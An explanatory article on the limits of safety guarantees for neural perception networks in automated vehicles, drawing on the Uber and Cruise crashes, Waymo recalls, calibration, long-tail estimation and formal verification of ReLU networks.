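# Do safety guarantees for neural perception require common sense? The case from city driving, and what explainable AI, hybrid AI and built-in knowledge add

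## What a perception network does and what a guarantee would mean

An automated vehicle relies on several software components working in sequence. The first is usually a perception network, a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Perception networks recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians well on most days, but they go wrong in situations their training did not cover, and such situations keep arising on city streets. The people who build and approve these vehicles therefore need to know whether anyone can guarantee safe behaviour from a system that only recognises patterns, or whether a guarantee would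 need something closer to human common sense.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines 3D object detection, the central task of perception, as finding every object that belongs to a predefined set of classes and placing a box around each. The output is a list of detections, each of the form (b, c, s). The box b = (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ) gives the object's centre, its length, width and height, and the direction θ it faces. The object's class is c, and s is a confidence score. For example, a detection might place a cyclist 18 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, facing away, with a score of 0.91.

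Developers have to fix the list of classes in advance, but cars will meet things that are not on it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that when electric scooters appeared, many training datasets contained none, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. The bounding box may be right and the label close enough, but the rider moves at the speed of a bicycle.

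To train the network, people first mark the correct boxes and classes in recorded sensor data. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to these labels. It minimises the average penalty, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a recording, yᵢ its label, f the network and L the penalty for the difference between the network's output and the label. Abrecht and colleagues point out two properties of this average. First, every example normally counts the same, although some mistakes are far more dangerous than others, so engineers who care about severity must give the dangerous cases more weight or show the network more of them. Second, the average represents the street only if the examples are a fair random sample of it, which is very hard to achieve because traffic is so varied.

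*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from the driverless-taxi company Waymo with up to 500 million weights, trained on more than 50 million examples from over ten US cities. Each example comes from a different ten-second stretch of driving. Labelling all of them by hand would have cost too much, so people labelled a subset, and a second model trained on that subset labelled the rest. The second model had the advantage of using frames recorded after the moment it was labelling. The network then trained further on 600,000 segments that people had labelled. Its training error kept falling as the data and the model grew, but by less and less. Li and colleagues attribute the flattening with more data to the limited quality of the automatic labels and to the sameness of driving data, even across separate recordings. The sameness is more worrying for safety, since another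 thousand hours of ordinary traffic will contain few situations that are not already in the training data.

Ordinary training does not ensure that a network's confidence score can be read as a probability, so objects scored 0.9 may not be correctly labelled nine times in ten. The score can also be unstable. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, a safety engineer then at Bosch, described how a network might score part of one video frame as 83% pedestrian, then score the same object as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next frame, even though a person could not tell the two frames apart.

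How a car uses the perception network's output depends on its design. In the classical design described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a prediction module forecasts the paths of detected objects over the next several seconds, a planning module computes a safe and comfortable path for the vehicle, and a control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. According to the survey *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), planning usually has three levels: a route to the destination, a choice of manoeuvre such as yielding or changing lane, and the detailed motion. The choice of manoeuvre often relies on a probabilistic model that accounts for several possible outcomes. The planner can therefore slow down in case a pedestrian at the kerb steps out, but only if the perception network has detected the pedestrian.

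Some newer systems merge these steps. The most direct designs in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) use a single network to turn a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command directly into a driving action. These designs produce no list of objects for an engineer to inspect, so any guarantee has to concern the driving itself. Other designs still learn object detection as a side task, partly to keep the system interpretable.

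### When an error becomes a failure

An automated vehicle only has to drive within its operational design domain. This is the stated range of roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which its makers intend it to operate. A domain might be "the streets of one city centre with speed limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, no snow". Within that domain, the vehicle has to drive without human help.

The description always leaves a great deal out. Abrecht and colleagues note that one can list the lanes, signs, lights and types of road user at a single intersection. But a camera-based network also depends on illumination, colour and texture, and at the level of pixels the combinations are practically endless. A description that covers the city centre also covers it on carnival day, yet Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, give carnival as an example of an event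 that may differ so strongly from the training data that the network's predictions go wrong.

A wrong prediction does not always cause an accident. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, use *error* only for a measurable malfunction of the network, such as a missed object, a phantom object or a box in the wrong place. A *failure* is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking. Abrecht and colleagues describe an error that causes no failure. A network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop for a different sign that also orders them to stop, so the car still stops.

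How much an error matters is partly a question of mechanics. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking that it would demand. For an object ahead that moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the speed at which the gap closes, R the distance and t the reaction time. Take a car at 50 km/h that closes on a stationary vehicle in its lane, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If the network detects the vehicle at 50 metres, the car must brake at about 2 m/s², which is gentle. At 10 metres the formula gives about 17 m/s², well beyond the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of emergency braking. Common accuracy scores count both misses alike. Phantoms have a cost too: in one recording a tracker reported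 a non-existent object ahead for 19 seconds, and the braking it would have called for added up to a loss of about 26 km/h.

On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. These figures depend on the thresholds and come from recorded data with no planner in the loop, so they do not measure how often a real car would have crashed. Still, they show why a network's accuracy is a poor measure of a vehicle's safety, because a vehicle can tolerate many errors and even a very accurate network may make a dangerous one.

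### What people mean by a guarantee

The word "guarantee" can mean three rather different things, and some disputes about whether anyone can guarantee the safety of a neural network are probably about which one people mean.

A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a stated property holds for every input or situation in a defined set. Suppose that a network f correctly finds the pedestrian in a photograph x. A proof could establish that f still finds the pedestrian in every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by no more than a small amount ε. That set contains more images than anyone could test, but it excludes even a photograph of the same pedestrian taken one step later, so the proof doesn't cover that photograph. A proof also needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct behaviour. The limit on pixel changes can be stated exactly, but "every image that contains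 a pedestrian" can't, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

A *statistical guarantee* bounds the rate of failure with a stated confidence, under stated assumptions about the data. Suppose a vehicle meets 3,000 pedestrians at crossings and detects every one. If its true miss rate were one in 1,000 or higher, it would detect all 3,000 less than 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497. So one can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. This bound holds only if the encounters are independent of one another and resemble future encounters, and both assumptions are open to dispute. For example, a test completed before electric scooters arrived gives no bound on how often the vehicle will misjudge their riders.

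A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which are built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, that it drives at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft required, for example, that the system's driving not cause a collision, but set no numerical level of performance.

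*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how part of such an argument might go. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the hazardous behaviour is continuing along the lane too fast to stop in time. The analysts work backwards and find that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because they had not specified that the domain contains hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. They therefore add hidden areas to the car's model of the world, require the car to respond to road users it cannot yet detect, and require labelled hidden areas in the training data. Each requirement then needs evidence that the car meets it, and a proof or a statistical bound can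 supply some of that evidence.

Even a good safety case leaves some risk, because developers cannot foresee every situation that a vehicle will meet. Nolte and colleagues state that uncertainty about the open world can never be eliminated. The safety case has to show that society can reasonably accept the remaining risk, which is a much weaker claim than "this car will not hit anyone".

### Where common sense comes in

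Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, of the supplier Valeo and Volkswagen, raised the question of common sense in a 2020 paper but set it aside within a paragraph. The paper lists five weaknesses of perception networks. Lack of *generalisation* means that accuracy drops when the data differ from the training data, as when a network trained in European-looking cities has to work in Asia. Lack of *robustness* means that disturbances of the input, such as dirt on the lens or a deliberately misleading sticker, degrade the result. Lack of *explainability* means that nobody can say rigorously which features or rules produced an output. Lack of *plausibility* covers physically impossible outputs, such as a pedestrian where none could be, and wrong answers given with high confidence. Lack of *efficiency* concerns the network's use of time, memory and computing power, which are limited in a car.

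They then divide the causes into two groups, by analogy with nature and nurture. Acquired causes arise in development, from how engineers specify the domain and the data, which network design they choose, how they train the network and what they do with its output. Inherited causes lie in the principles on which current AI works. They thought common sense would contribute to a fundamental improvement, but doubted that those principles could produce common sense. They left the problem to research on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human abilities), from which they expected little in the short term, and accepted the inherited causes as given. The rest of the paper deals with the acquired ones.

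This was a sensible choice for engineers building a car in 2020, but it is now partly out of date because vision-language models, large models trained on images and text, can answer questions about traffic scenes in words. However much common sense these models have, common sense is no longer a matter only for distant research. The division also does not cover problems that come from neither the principles of AI nor mistakes in training. Nolte and colleagues stress that the pedestrian hidden behind the parked car is as much a problem for hand-written software as for a neural network. Abrecht and colleagues put such concerns in a separate category, the open world. Common sense would arguably help most here, since people use it to deal with situations they weren't told to expect.

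Sämann and colleagues do not define the term. A working definition for driving is general knowledge of three kinds, together with the ability to apply it to situations not met before:

- *How objects behave.* A pedestrian who passes behind a van still exists, and a ball that rolls into the road keeps rolling.
- *What people intend.* A child who runs towards the kerb after that ball may not stop there, while a man with his back to the road is probably not about to cross.
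- *What social rules and authority require.* A police officer's signal overrides a green light, and a driver lets a funeral procession pass.

Much of this does not fit in a list of boxes. *AutoDrive-QA* (2025) tested vision-language models with multiple-choice questions about driving. It found that perception and prediction errors came mainly from misreading the scene, while planning errors owed more to faulty reasoning. It concluded that models need a firm knowledge of traffic law and driving etiquette as well as the visual context.

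Common sense seems to help with some of the five weaknesses more than others. It is directly relevant to generalisation and plausibility. It may help with some disturbances of the input and do nothing against others. It is hard to see how it would make a network more explainable, and if it comes as a much larger model, it will make the network less efficient.

Whether safety needs common sense involves three questions: whether driving well in city traffic requires it, whether a guarantee requires it, and whether it would be enough for a guarantee. The answers can differ. A shuttle that drives slowly along a fenced lane and stops for any obstacle could have a strong guarantee without common sense. City traffic is harder because a car that stops for everything blocks ambulances and risks being hit from behind. A car might also drive very well for years even though nobody could have shown in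 advance that it would. Human drivers have common sense and still crash, which suggests that it would not be enough for a guarantee. Nobody has ever proved that a human driver is safe, yet the new UN rules use a competent human driver as the standard to meet.

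## How perception networks fail on city streets

Perception networks are trained to match the labels on recorded scenes, and most of the ways they fail follow from that. But a car can also act dangerously when its perception network has worked well, because the planner responded badly to a correct description of the scene. We can judge whether a failure shows a lack of common sense only if we know which part of the system went wrong and why.

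### Fixed classes and changing streets

A network that sorts objects into classes typically computes a raw value zᵢ for each class i and converts these values into scores with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's class scores always add up to 1. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and the network computes raw values of 4, 1 and 0 for a person on an electric scooter. The score for "pedestrian" is about 0.94. The network cannot indicate that the rider is none of the three, because lowering one class's score raises the others.

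Designers often add a class for "background" or "other", but the network may put unfamiliar objects there too, because it learns the class from whatever people left unlabelled in the training data. Those objects then disappear from the description of the scene. A generic "unknown object" class is safer, since the car can at least steer around the object. But the prediction module relies on an object's class to forecast where it will go, and an unknown object might be a plastic bag or a child in a costume.

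Streets also differ from the recordings a network was trained on, a difference engineers call distribution shift. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. For example, a network might miss 0.1% of pedestrians on dry roads and 5% in snow. If 1% of the pedestrians in the test data appear in snow, the network misses 0.15% overall. In a city where 30% of encounters with pedestrians happen in snow, the same network misses about 1.6%, roughly ten times the rate in the test.

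In a 2016 interview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that driverless cars did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain and anything they had not seen before, and might not cope with the driving style of New York. He quotes the interview in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, where he concedes that snow and rain have since become less of a problem. That is unsurprising, since developers can go out and record conditions they know are missing from their data, but they can't do this for conditions nobody has thought of.

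Another kind of shift occurs when familiar things change meaning. A green light means "go" in almost every recording, but not when a police officer stands in the junction with a raised hand. Traffic cones close a lane when they are lined up across it, but not when they are stacked on a verge. More recordings of green lights and cones will help only if they include enough of these unusual arrangements, labelled with their meaning.

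### Accidental cues

A network will use any feature of the data that helps it match the labels, even one unrelated to the object. In a well-known example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), image classifiers recognised cows on grass but often failed to recognise them on a beach. Grass predicted cows well in the training photographs, so the networks had learned to rely on it.

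Something similar could easily happen in traffic. If most of the police officers in a dataset stand next to a patrol car, a network could learn to recognise officers partly by the car and then miss one who has arrived on foot. An ordinary test won't reveal this, because developers usually test on a set-aside part of the same recordings, where most officers also stand next to patrol cars. Someone has to suspect that the network relies on the car and look for scenes that show officers without one.

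Relying on context can be reasonable, and people do it too. A vague shape at a bus stop is more likely to be a person than the same shape in the middle of a field. Context becomes a problem when a network gives it so much weight that even a clear view of the object can't outweigh it.

### Scores that are too high

A planner can allow for a doubtful detection by slowing down, so an error matters less if the network gives it a low score. But networks' scores tend to be too high. A network is *calibrated* if its scores can be read as probabilities. If only 800 of 1,000 objects with a score of 0.9 belong to the stated class, the network is overconfident by ten percentage points at that score.

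*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the large image classifiers of the time were often badly overconfident, more so than older and smaller ones. One cause is the usual training penalty, −log p, where p is the network's score for the correct class. The penalty reaches zero only when p reaches 1, so training can keep reducing it by raising p on examples the network already labels correctly, long after accuracy has stopped improving.

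The paper also popularised a simple repair called temperature scaling, which divides all the raw values by a number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the raw values of 4, 1 and 0 for the scooter rider become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "pedestrian" falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network still classifies the rider as a pedestrian. Engineers choose T to fit labelled recordings not used for training, so the correction is right on average for similar data but may be quite wrong for a street that looks different.

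Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that ReLU networks, a very common type, become highly confident far from their training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so if an input is scaled up without limit, the raw values eventually grow in proportion, and so do the gaps between them. For almost every input, this pushes the top score towards 1. Doubling raw values of 4, 1 and 0, for example, lifts the top score from 0.94 to more than 0.99. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes the score drop when the input is unlike anything in training, which is why some developers add a separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't show that an odd street scene will get a high score, because real camera images have a limited range of brightness.

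### The long tail

Marcus thinks the underlying problem is edge cases, unusual situations that nobody can list in advance. For example, a car might not recognise a parade because a crowd looks different from the individual people in its training data. He also cites a driverless car that got stuck in concrete. He argues that these systems will always encounter something new, however much data they train on.

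This claim is about what engineers call the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together make up a steady share of what a vehicle meets. It sounds impossible to measure, since it concerns things that haven't happened yet. But there is a simple way to estimate how often a new kind will turn up. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime work on codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N observations include N₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, then

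P(the next observation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a developer sorts 1,000,000 scenes into kinds and finds 2,000 kinds with only one scene each. The chance that the next scene is of a new kind is then about 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%. If each scene lasts ten seconds, a car would meet a new kind about once every 83 minutes of driving.

The estimate works because the next scene on the road is about as likely to be of a new kind as a scene picked at random from the million is to have no match among the other 999,999. A scene has no match exactly when its kind occurred only once, which is true of 2,000 scenes in the million.

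The estimate gives the current chance of meeting a new kind of scene, which may fall quickly or slowly as the fleet drives on. If there are about 5,400 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in a million, a million scenes will contain about 2,000 of them exactly once, which gives the 0.2%. After ten million scenes, the fleet will have met practically all of them. If there are instead about 200,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, a million scenes will again contain about 2,000 of them exactly once, so the estimate is the same. But after ten million scenes, the chance of a new kind will still be about 0.18%. This second case is a long tail in the troublesome sense, since ten times as much driving reduces the chance of a new kind by only a tenth. A developer can tell the two cases apart by counting the kinds that occurred exactly twice in the first million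 scenes, which would be about 1,000 in the first case and about ten in the second.

All of this depends heavily on how someone divides scenes into kinds. If "animal on the road" is a single kind, a million scenes will probably contain it many times, and a llama will not count as new. If every arrangement of cones is its own kind, almost every construction site is new and the estimate rises. If every distinct image is its own kind, the estimate reaches 100%. It is sensible to group scenes that call for the same response, but that requires already knowing which differences matter, and the cases that surprise developers are often those in which an apparently minor difference mattered.

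The formula also assumes that scenes are drawn independently from the streets where the car will drive. If a fleet meets one parade and records 400 scenes of it, parades will count as seen 400 times instead of once, and the estimate will be too low. It is therefore better to count separate events than scenes. The estimate also applies only to the conditions it was drawn from, so a figure from Phoenix does not apply to a winter in Boston.

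Finally, a car may safely handle something new to it, such as a llama, by stopping, and may mishandle something it has met thousands of times. Most of the accidents and recalls of recent years involved things that every developer knew about, such as pedestrians, school buses, flooded roads and rows of cones.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software had computed in the last seconds before the crash.

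The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and was about 110 metres away. By the braking formula given earlier, with no allowance for reaction time, a deceleration of less than 2 m/s² would have been enough to stop. The lidar picked her up shortly afterwards, and the software then changed its mind about her again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
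|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the same two forecasts |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moving into the car's path |

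Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without a record of Herzberg's steady walk across the road, it had to base its forecast on what objects of the new class usually do. Vehicles and bicycles follow their lane, and "other" objects stay where they are. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

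The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Stopping in time would have required a deceleration of about 8 m/s², close to the limit of emergency braking. But Uber's engineers, worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, had programmed a one-second delay and relied on the safety driver to act. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, which the board named as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

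Detection therefore worked early, but interpretation failed, partly because the object's classification kept changing and partly because the software was designed to discard the object's history. The choice of action failed because of the delay. Uber later ran the recording through revised software that kept the history and allowed for pedestrians anywhere on the road. According to the company, the new version would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

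The other case happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

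Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical part. The report came out in January 2024. According to Exponent, the software had wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side impact. The programmed response to a minor side impact was to pull over and clear the road. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them, so its description of the scene included nobody under the car.

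Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after such a collision. Detection and interpretation had both failed, which led the car to pull over. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape, and the planner responded as its designers intended to the collision that the software had reported.

### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to describe it in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where the cars may go. The reports normally contain more detail about a defect than the company's press statements, but they are still the company's own account. Waymo left the field for the cause empty in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, so readers have to infer the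 causes from the descriptions of the defect and its remedy.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, describes Waymo cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software sometimes determined that a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had updated every car by 17 November 2025. The software had detected the bus and at first responded correctly, but it then predicted the bus's next move wrongly and applied the rule against holding up buses instead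 of the rule to stay stopped.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, because Waymo cars had continued to pass stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at a lower speed. It chose the wrong action after detecting the hazard correctly. The agency's summary, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), states that the software may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads. The defect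 affected 3,791 vehicles.

Why it failed is less clear. Waymo describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, where a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. This suggests that the planner may have given more weight to keeping moving on those roads. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and weather in which they were likely to meet a flooded fast road. This changed the operational design domain, but not how the cars behaved when they reached a flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

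Construction zones were the most persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a neighbouring lane and entered an active work area. Waymo says the cars put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

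The "and/or" covers two different faults: an error of detection or interpretation, where the car doesn't recognise a construction zone, and an error in choosing an action, where it recognises the zone but enters it to avoid another hazard. The Phoenix events seem to be of the first type, while Waymo gives both explanations for the Bay Area. The remedy dealt with both faults by improving recognition, giving construction zones a higher priority and slowing the car whenever it detects that it may be in one. In mid-June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) still described the remedy as under development. The cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the remedy by 29 June.

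Waymo's recall 26E086, filed on 19 November, concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Eight cars had entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, without any collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. Wilkins, linking to the recall report, also quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which combines recognition with action.

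On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), it said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV said the latest incident, on Highway 101 near Burlingame, had happened despite the earlier restrictions and corrections.

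It also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked the shoulder too. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other cities, although *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

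The other recall of 19 November, which followed a collision, concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, at least at first, but it apparently did not act on the assumption that an order still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight.

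### Does "lack of common sense" describe these failures?

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity, in which people wave one another through and improvise when the traffic lights fail, and that this was always going to be the hard part for driverless cars. Hogan gives the example of first encountering a traffic break after moving to California, when a patrol car swerved across the road with its lights flashing. Hogan had no idea what this was, but slowed down and stayed behind the car because the officer probably didn't want to be passed.

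The traffic break is probably the best example for this view. No traffic sign announces it, and a driver who has never heard of it can still work out what to do from general knowledge about the police. The June update is an example of narrower knowledge. According to the recall report, it improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only where a car has detected signs of a construction zone. A traffic break can happen miles from any construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280. However, neither the DMV nor Waymo has publicly explained what the car's software computed there, and the car may not have recognised the patrol car as a police vehicle.

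The hidden officer and the woman under the Cruise taxi also fit the label fairly well. Both cases involve things that continue to exist, or to matter, when they are out of sight. A human driver who had just hit somebody and couldn't see her would worry about where she was. But engineers did not need to give the cars a general understanding of objects to fix these defects. They could make the Cruise taxi stay put after such a collision, and a car can store an officer's last signal until it receives another one. The Uber crash did not require a general understanding of objects to fix either. Discarding an object's past movement because its classification has changed defies common sense, but it is also a plain design error, and Uber fixed it by keeping the data.

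The flooded road is a poor example of a lack of common sense. The car's software identified the water as possibly impassable but gave that too little weight. Human drivers do this too, which is why the US National Weather Service runs a campaign with the slogan "Turn Around Don't Drown". The ramp signs in Phoenix look like an ordinary failure of recognition. The school bus case suggests that social knowledge isn't simply missing, because the car moved off as a courtesy to the bus. It applied a piece of social knowledge where it didn't belong, and did worse than it would have done without it. Common sense does include knowing when a courtesy is out of place, but by that definition nearly any mistake that a sensible person would have avoided counts as a lack of common sense, and the label no longer helps an engineer work out what went wrong.

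In other cases, nobody has established the cause. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened during school drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver might have slowed to a crawl there before seeing any child step out. The investigators will have to determine whether the car had slowed enough. The cause could be a lack of general knowledge, a speed setting or the physical limits of braking.

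The stated causes mostly support the less dramatic diagnosis of wrong priorities, missed signs and lost data. But they come largely from the companies, which have an interest in describing each defect as specific and fixable. If a defect is specific, the remedy should work. Yet Waymo's reports and the press coverage of the November recall describe at least 24 entries into construction zones or closed lanes between April and November 2026, 11 of them after the June remedy. The violations around school buses also continued after their remedy. One would expect this pattern if each repair covered the cases that had already occurred and the next construction site was laid out a little differently.

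This does not prove that a general ability is missing, since a specific defect can also survive a bad repair, and the fleet grew between June and November, which by itself would produce more incidents. A test on construction sites that differ from all those behind the earlier recalls would help to decide between the two explanations. California is asking for similar evidence. Before Waymo may return to the state's freeways, it has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

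## What can be proved about a perception network

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody has recorded, while a test on new construction sites can show how a car behaves only at those sites. Researchers can now prove some properties of networks with over a hundred million weights. They can also prove that a vehicle stays in its lane as long as its perception errors stay within certain limits. But nobody can prove that a network will recognise every pedestrian or every closed lane, mainly because nobody can state exactly what such a proof would have to show.

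### How to verify a network

To verify a network, an engineer first chooses a region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε. The engineer then states a property the output should have. For a photograph of a pedestrian, the property might be that the raw value for "pedestrian" is higher than for any other class. A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property is false. It may find one, prove that none exists or run out of time.

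ReLU networks consist of weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This one is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the property to prove is y > 0.7.

The simplest method passes lower and upper limits through the network one layer at a time. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so does h₂. These limits allow y to be as low as 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the method can't prove that y > 0.7.

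The property is nevertheless true. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The interval method gives too low a bound because it ignores the dependence between h₁ and h₂. h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and then h₂ is 1.0 rather than 0.8.

A better method preserves the connection by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1. It follows that h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and therefore

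y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1 ≥ 0.7

This bound is slightly too low to prove the property, which requires y to be more than 0.7. The verifier must therefore split the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. The network is linear within each case, and the bound rises to the true minimum of 0.8.

Splitting into cases always gives an answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with every neuron (a single unit such as h₁) whose input might be positive or negative. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford presented Reluplex, a verifier that made exact search practical for small networks by splitting a neuron's input into cases only when necessary. The best verifiers today compute straight-line bounds on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose.

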